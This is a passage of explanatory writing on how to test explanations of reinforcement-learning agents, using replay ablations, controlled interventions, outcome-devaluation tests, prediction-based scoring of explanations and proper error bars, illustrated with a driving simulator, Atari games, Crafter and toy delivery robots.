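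Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) avoid the problem in *D'BEAST* by replaying a fixed training log. Their agent drives a simulated car around a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. It learns a table of action values by Q-learning and, when tested, always takes the highest-valued action. The decision claim is therefore true by design, and the open question is which experiences produced the values in the table.

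They call an experience "bad" if it involved a safety or task event, such as a collision, leaving the road or touching the edge of the lane. They then ran through the log three times from the same starting table:

- The *full* replay keeps every update and reproduces the trained agent exactly.
- The *skip* replay leaves out the updates from bad experiences.
- The *neutralise* replay keeps those updates but removes the penalties for the events.

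Training had six stages, each starting from the table the previous one produced. In each stage, Irfan and colleagues tested the three resulting drivers from the same 40 starting positions:

| Stage | Full | Skip | Neutralise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

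On the full task, the trained agent reached the goal 33 times and the other two never did. In three of the easier stages, the bad experiences made almost no difference.

Neutralising did more harm than skipping in the loop and pedestrian stages, even though it removes less. A neutralised experience loses its penalty but keeps its other rewards, such as those for progress along the road. The agent can therefore learn from it that a dangerous action is good, whereas it learns nothing about the action from a skipped experience.

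To study individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues took cases in which the trained agent reached the goal and one of the other drivers failed. In each case, they looked at the failing driver's final ten decisions and picked the last one where the trained agent would have acted differently. Merging duplicates left 47 decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal or neutralisation would change the trained agent's choice. In 46 of the 47, they found a group that switched the choice to the failing driver's action, and the median group size was one experience.

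In one case, the trained agent steered left and braked, while the skip driver drove straight with the throttle open and left the road. The explanation is a single event in training episode 435, when the agent drove straight in the same state and left the road.

| Episode 435 event | Left and brake, minus straight and throttle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | Left and brake |
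| Removed | −1.49 | Straight and throttle |

The whole event changed the difference by 7.63. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of that, and the other 1.97 comes from the event's remaining reward and from the end of the episode, which cut off any later reward. It is therefore correct for this log to say that the agent brakes here because it once left the road, but not quite correct to say that it brakes because of the penalty for leaving the road, since it would still have narrowly chosen to brake without the penalty.

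Several controls support the result. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never changed the choice, but this is weak evidence because most updates in a table can't affect a distant entry. A stricter control removed ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same state, and this changed 6 of the 26 decisions that had any. So decisions sometimes depend on other experiences as well as the bad ones.

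Irfan and colleagues also let a failing driver reach the decision and then handed control to the trained agent. The agent reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs. In the other 6, it took over at most four steps before the car left the road, too late to prevent this. With the explaining experiences removed, the agent failed in all 9 runs.

These results have serious limits. Many choices in the full task are near-ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two highest values on one set of test drives, so removing almost anything relevant might switch them. In 4 of the 47 decisions, the values were exactly equal and the order of the actions in the list determined the choice. The trained agent had passed through the relevant state in only 38 of the 140 cases behind the 47 decisions, so many of the explanations concern states it rarely visits. Each stage was trained only once. On the full task,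 the skip replay dropped 75,614 of 344,627 updates (22%), and no comparison run dropped as many ordinary updates. Part of the fall from 33 to 0 could therefore come from losing that much training of any kind.

The fixed log also limits the replay. If the car had not left the road in episode 435, it would have had different experiences in episode 436, and the replay can't include them. Exact replay isn't available for a neural network, where every update can affect every state, so researchers estimate influence instead. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) measures how individual records affect the policy update in the round of training that used them. *RL-IF* (2026) finds that measuring only one round misses longer-term effects. In Lunar Lander, a record's influence changed as the measurement included more later rounds, and the one-round method tended to overestimate the long-term value of records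 from late in an episode.

### "Little changed, so the agent relied on it little"

D'BEAST found large effects. When an ablation has a small effect, it doesn't follow that the agent hardly used the removed part, although people often conclude this. For example, on a wet floor, Robot A estimates −90 for left and 9 for right, so it turns right. If we set the left estimate to zero, it compares 0 with 9 and still turns right. If we set only the right estimate to zero, it compares −90 with 0 and turns right again. Neither ablation changes the robot's choice, even though it chooses entirely by comparing these two estimates.

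Redundancy causes the same mistake when we remove parts of the training. On a wet floor, the damage penalty and the delivery reward are each enough to make turning right better than turning left. If we retrain robot A without one of them, it will still turn right, and from that test alone we would conclude that the term we removed didn't matter. If we remove both, turning left is better by 1, because less reward is deducted for the left route.

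Networks also have redundancy. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a language model's run on one grid into its run on another, where the best move was different. Copying into any one of three tested layers never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying into every layer at once always did. An investigator who tested only single layers might have concluded that the model did not use the goal's location.

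A network can also compensate for what we remove. If we retrain robot B without its view of the water, it may learn to turn right just as reliably by using the yellow sign. That would show that the view of the water isn't necessary for learning the turn, even though the original robot B relied on nothing else.

Psychologists often train a network to predict people's choices, remove the rewards from its input, and take a small loss of accuracy as a sign that the people paid little attention to rewards. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested this inference on simulated participants whose reliance on rewards was known. The participants chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much they followed learned rewards rather than a habit of repeating or avoiding their last choice. At weight 1 they chose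 by learned rewards alone, apart from a 10% chance of choosing at random.

After training three kinds of network on these choices, Xie gave each participant's record the rewards of another participant, kept the choices as they were, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The same swap in the rule that had actually generated the choices gave the correct size of the effect. At weight 1, the average loss (the negative log of the probability given to the actual choice) rose as follows:

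| Predictor | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| True generating rule | 2.067 |
| GRU (a small recurrent network) | 0.458 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.194 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.084 |

The probability that LLaMA typically assigned to the actual choice fell from about 68% to 56%, while the probability under the true rule fell from about 70% to 9%. Someone who saw only LLaMA's result could easily conclude that these participants cared little about rewards, even though they had learned only from rewards.

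The networks could predict choices without seeing the rewards because the choices already carried some information about them. A participant who keeps picking the same option has probably been rewarded for it. When Xie retrained LLaMA with no rewards, it still gave the actual choice a typical probability of about 62%, against 25% for guessing.

Models that predicted choices better did not always respond better to the swap. A simple reward-learning model predicted choices less well than all three networks, but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's. In a second task, with rewards spread over a map, LLaMA did better than the simple model on both measures, so neither kind of model is safe to trust without a check.

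Large effects can mislead too. In a further test, Xie deleted the rewards from the Transformer's input instead of swapping them. The loss rose by 0.220 when the participants relied on rewards and by 0.257 when they ignored them completely. Part of the increase may have occurred because deletion shifts the remaining entries in the sequence, giving the network an input unlike any it had trained on.

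The same doubt applies to the "value neurons" that Xu and colleagues found in a language model. These are the 1% of activations in a layer that a probe relied on most to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Setting them to zero in one early layer at a time cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3% on average, while zeroing random sets left it at 74.6%. Factual recall hardly declined in the one layer where they tested it. But Xu and colleagues note that their neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing those could severely impair the model's reasoning whether or not it uses an estimate of its own success.

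### Controls an ablation needs

An ablation needs a control that removes the same amount of something else, such as Taufeeque and colleagues' random sets of 37 channels. The control should match the ablation in every way except the one being tested. For the value neurons, that would mean removing random neurons with equally large activations. For the skip replay, it would mean dropping 75,614 ordinary updates from similar states.

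Claims about training also need several training runs, because agents trained in the same way can differ greatly, as the cart-pole controllers did across random seeds. If removing a reward has no effect, a single ablated agent will still do worse than a single ordinary agent half the time. With five of each, every ablated agent will do worse than every ordinary one only 1 time in 252. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one Sokoban network in detail and then found the same kinds of channels in four others.

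Ablation studies should also include a case with a known answer. Irfan and colleagues included FrozenLake, a game in which falling into a hole ends the episode but carries no penalty. Neutralising a penalty of zero should have no effect, and they found none. A case with a known effect is just as important, because a method that never finds an effect would also pass the FrozenLake test. Robots A and B would provide both kinds of case, since a procedure for detecting value comparisons should find one in robot A and none in robot B. If it can't do that, there is little point in trying it on a large network.

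Finally, the investigator should predict the direction of the change beforehand, because many edits change behaviour in no meaningful way. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), even inserting a neutral sentence into a model's reasoning changed its preferred action 9.6% of the time. *ManipScope* (2026) reports replacing a robot-control model's internal representation of the future with one from a run with a different goal. The robot's commands changed, but the test did not establish that they moved towards the new goal. If the investigators had counted any change as a success, they would have reported that the robot acts on its predictions of the future.

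## Behavioural tests: predictions the explanation must get right

We can also predict the direction of a change in behaviour and then test the prediction by altering the agent's surroundings, without editing its network. For example, removing the yellow sign from a wet floor can show whether a robot turns right because of the sign or because of the water.

### From a reason to a prediction

To test a reason this way, an investigator has to:

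1. Name the feature or outcome that supposedly matters.
2. Change that and nothing else.
3. Write down beforehand what the agent will do if the reason is correct, and what it will do if a rival reason is correct.
4. Make a control change of similar size to something that shouldn't matter.
5. Run the agent and compare its actions with the predictions.

"It turned right because going left scores worse" isn't specific enough for the first step. The investigator has to add what makes left worse, such as the water, and how the robot could know about it. The control in step 4 serves the same purpose as a control in an ablation. If the robot also changes its turn when somebody takes down a poster, its reaction to the missing sign is much weaker evidence for the explanation.

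### Testing explanations of Atari agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) applied this approach to saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of the screen. In 11 papers on reinforcement learning, they found 46 claims that used such maps as evidence. Forty of these claims proposed explanations for the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some were almost unfalsifiable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

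"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends writing each claim in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which results in this behaviour. The paper then tests three claims about actor-critic agents by changing the state of the game itself instead of blurring pixels, so the network still gets a picture that the game could produce.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the highlighting became weaker after a shift to the left and stronger after a shift to the right, so it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

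In the maze game Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, yet the highlighting of the score over time was almost the same as in the ordinary game. The map therefore couldn't show which changes would harm the agent's play.

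The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. Moving enemies nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, with correlations ranging from −0.063 to 0.039 across the five enemies.

These results are strong evidence against inferring explanations from saliency maps. They are weaker evidence about the agents, because two of the three tests measured the map and not the behaviour. An agent could aim at tunnels even if its saliency map doesn't follow them. To test that, we would move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes to the new location. The Amidar test measured behaviour, but a fall in reward doesn't establish that the agent used the score as a guide, since a strange number on the screen could disrupt the network in other ways. A more specific test would display the score that normally appears at another point in the game. If the agent uses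 the score as a guide, it should make the move it usually makes at that point.

Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which change other relevant things along with the intended one. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

Even a clean change can make a task harder, so a worse result doesn't necessarily mean that the agent relied on the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by making games easier. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use that paddle to locate the ball. Importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would probably think the agent was watching the ball. In one modified game, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches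 the agent. An agent that tracks the ball should do as well as before, but one that tracks the opponent's paddle should miss.

Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored worse on the modified versions. To check that the changes made the games simpler, they had 128 people each play one game and then a variation of it. They report that people, unlike the agents, coped well. This comparison helps rule out difficulty as the reason the agents did worse, but not unfamiliarity. People know what a parked car is, whereas a network trained on moving traffic may fail on a screen of stationary cars without having relied on any particular shortcut. The Pong test is more convincing because it tests two specific explanations against each other.

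A baseline can also change what a result means. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to reach a coin at the end of each level in the game CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. But an agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often. "It runs to the end of the level" is therefore a good explanation of most of their behaviour, but the coin still had some influence.

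### Moving the sign and changing the payoff

We can now test the three delivery robots. Robot B reacts to the sheen of water and robot C to the yellow sign. Robot A compares estimated returns, and we need two versions of it. One stores a precomputed estimate for each turn, as Q-learning does. The other predicts where each turn leads and checks the current reward for that route. Suppose both versions use the water to recognise a wet floor.

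| Test | A, looking ahead | A, stored values | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor with sign (no change) | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Wet floor, sign removed | Right | Right | Right | **Left** |
| Dry floor, sign added | Left | Left | Left | **Right** |
| Wet floor with sign, right now pays −100 | **Left** | Right | Right | Right |

The two sign tests identify robot C but provide little evidence about the decision claim. They show which feature the choice depends on, but not whether the robot uses that feature to estimate returns and then chooses by those estimates. If robot A had learned its estimates from the sign, it would fail both tests as robot C does, even though it would still choose by estimated return.

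In the last test, the floor is wet and the payoffs are −90 for going left and −100 for going right, so a robot that compares current payoffs should drive left into the water. The reflexes of robots B and C would not make them do that. The test works only if the payoff for going right is below −90. At −50, right would still be better and all four robots would turn right. On a dry floor without a sign, all four already go left, so the test would not distinguish them there.

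Suppose an investigator starts by considering the four robots equally likely, so the decision claim has a probability of 1/2. If the robot reacts to water in the sign tests, that rules out robot C and raises the probability to 2/3. If it then turns left in the payoff test, the decision claim is certain, provided the robot is one of these four. If it turns right, the probability falls only to 1/2, because the version of robot A with stored values also turns right.

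A robot might also turn left because it avoids any corridor with a large penalty, without comparing it with anything. We can test this fifth possibility by setting the right corridor to −80. The robot that looks ahead should turn right, since −80 is better than −90, while the penalty-avoiding robot should still go left. A stronger test is to try many payoffs and predict that the robot will switch at −90. If it switches at −60 instead, it may be comparing returns but underestimating the damage.

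### Outcome devaluation

The payoff test comes from research on animal learning, where psychologists call it *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then made some rats averse to the food they had earned and the others averse to the second food. In a later test without food, the first group pressed less than the second. The second group is a good control because those rats had acquired an equally strong aversion, but to a food that did not depend on pressing the lever.

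Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, use reinforcement learning to explain such results. An animal that looks ahead expects a particular food, so it presses the lever less once it dislikes that food. An animal that relies on a stored value for pressing the lever keeps pressing, because that value doesn't record what the reward was. Rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training, but after long training with one lever and one food they keep pressing.

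Psychologists call the second pattern habitual, but in Daw and colleagues' model the animal still compares values, although they are old. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* compares this account with the classic theory of habits. In both accounts, people respond to past rewards instead of current goals, so well-practised behaviour should persist. The payoff test therefore can't distinguish robot A from robot B if robot A uses stored values. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to edit the stored values.

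Devaluation also requires that the agent can learn of the new payoff without relearning the action. The rats were tested without food because a rat that pressed the lever and received the disliked food could learn from that to stop pressing. With the robot, we could change a list of corridor payoffs that it reads before each trip. We could also place it inside the right corridor, let it experience the −100 there, then return it to the junction and record only its first turn. If its network is frozen and its input contains no information about payoffs, it can't learn of the change. It will turn right whatever its reasons were, so the test can't distinguish between them.

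People can fail for the same reason. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) re-examined experiments in which people kept pressing a key for a food after eating their fill of it, which other researchers had taken as a sign of habit. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, most of their 107 participants adjusted their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, habit-like responses were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions about the change. We should therefore check that an agent has registered a new payoff before concluding that it ignores payoffs.

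Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) adapted the test for artificial agents in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent first learns that one exit gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The first exit's reward then falls to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that exit, which it can't leave without ending the episode. If the agent can combine the new reward with what it has learned about the rest of the environment, it should head for the second exit from almost everywhere outside the zone.

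Three simple agents all learned a model of the environment and performed similarly in the first stage, but only one adapted. The second updated its stored values only for the states it was visiting, so its values for other states stayed out of date. The third predicted two steps ahead but assumed it would keep behaving as before. Two well-known deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly.

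All three simple agents chose actions by comparing estimated values, so failing the test is poor evidence against the decision claim. We should also record the agent's choice, not just its return. In this experiment, an agent with no model kept going to the first exit and earned 1 each time, while the two that failed to adapt mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Judged by return alone, the agent whose preference hadn't changed would seem to have adapted better.

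### Moving the missing fact

Liu and colleagues trained a controller for tool-using language models. It predicts a score for each kind of action and chooses the highest-scoring one. To test whether the controller's choices depend on where a missing fact can be found, they built 24 pairs of situations in which the agent lacks the same fact. In one version the fact is somewhere in the environment, so the agent should look it up, while in the other only the user knows it, so the agent should ask.

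The controller had a fixed preference: it ranked looking things up above asking in both versions of all 24 pairs, and so got no pair right. If Liu and colleagues had scored each situation separately, it would have been right in 24 of 48, about the same as guessing. Scoring by pair separates the two, because a controller that guessed independently in each situation would get about six pairs right, and would get none only about once in a thousand tries.

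The decision claim is true here by design, since the controller picks the action with the highest predicted score. The more useful explanation, that it chose to look something up *because the answer was in the environment*, fails. Anyone who saw only the situations where looking up was correct would find that explanation very convincing.

The result doesn't show why the controller fails. The controller's input is only the last twelve turns of a conversation, cut to a fixed length, and may not always contain enough information to tell where the fact is. If that causes the failure, the explanation would still be false, but engineers would need to give the controller more information instead of training it differently.

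### Scoring explanations by their predictions

The tests described so far each examine one explanation of one agent. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to score many explanations. They trained three deep Q-networks to play the survival game Crafter with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one is penalised for attacking monsters. They then wrote 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question such as why the agent makes a pickaxe instead of a sword.

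A language model answers the question, and an evaluator, also a language model, turns the answer into five predictions. Each consists of a claim, an edit to the game state and the action that the policy should then take. The researchers make each edit and run the policy, and the score is the share of predictions that match what the policy does.

Kim and colleagues' own method, FAX, applies similar tests before giving an answer. It drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the policy, and removes or rewrites any that fail.

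| How the explanation was produced | Predictions correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Draft based on the tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised without testing | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Draft revised after testing (FAX) | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency is nearly useless as a guide to accuracy here. Revising the draft without testing it didn't help. Kim and colleagues scored both kinds of revision on identical drafts, and revision with testing scored 0.22 higher than revision without it (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). With a smaller evaluator, FAX scored only 0.28 but still ranked first.

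Part of the gain may come from overlap between the method and the score, because FAX may report the result of an edit to the scenario's state and the evaluator can then propose the same edit to the same state. In a second experiment, on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they describe no such discount for Crafter. They also note that they ran no control in which an agent made as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims. No people took part. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for testing explanations by what people can do with them, not only by how well people feel they understand.

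All three policies are deep Q-networks, so the explanation "it made a pickaxe because it rated the pickaxe highest" is true whenever the agent makes a pickaxe. That explanation would get no credit in this test, because it doesn't help anyone predict what the policy will rate highest after an edit. A good score shows that an explanation identifies features the action depends on, but the score would be just as high for a policy that responded to those features without computing any values.

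Another problem is that the evaluator takes its tests from each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few safe claims gets easier tests than a more ambitious one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) separates two qualities that a single score mixes up. *Precision* is how often the predictions people draw from an explanation are correct, and *generality* concerns how widely the explanation applies to new inputs. If people can't infer anything about an input from the explanation, the paper calls that input unsimulatable.

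"The robot avoids bad outcomes" gives no definite prediction for an unmarked wet floor, so it can't be wrong there. "It turns right at this junction when the yellow sign is up" could be perfectly precise but cover only one place. The fairest comparison uses a fixed set of test states, chosen before anyone reads the explanations. Suppose one explanation gives a prediction in 30 of 100 states and is right in 27, while another gives a prediction in 80 and is right in 64. The first is more precise (90% against 80%), but the second correctly predicts more than twice as many states, so reporting precision alone would favour the explanation that covers less.

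Some predictions are also easy without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. In Kim and colleagues' tests on tabular data, a language model that couldn't query the classifiers scored 0.74 on three familiar datasets, slightly above FAX's 0.70, apparently because it already knew what tends to predict diabetes or reoffending. When the researchers retrained each classifier without its most important feature, the language model's score fell (the paper gives both 0.68 and 0.60), while FAX scored 0.71.

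### Sample size and error bars

A pass rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of tests, and it needs an error bar. The usual formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

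with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Correct predictions | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 0 of 24 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 14% |

After 20 correct predictions out of 20, the true rate could still be 85%. An explanation needs 73 correct predictions in a row to raise the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval to 95%. An investigator needs roughly 140 tests to estimate a rate near 90% to within about five percentage points, and 385 if the rate is near 50%.

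These figures assume that the tests are independent. If the robot always does the same thing in the same state, running it 20 times at one junction counts as one test, and 20 junctions with identical lighting and flooring may not be much better. Liu and colleagues compared their controller's choices with simpler rules over 120 random divisions of the same 82 families of related tasks. When they treated the families, rather than the divisions, as independent, the error bars became about six to eight times as wide, and all three of the controller's apparent advantages became compatible with zero.
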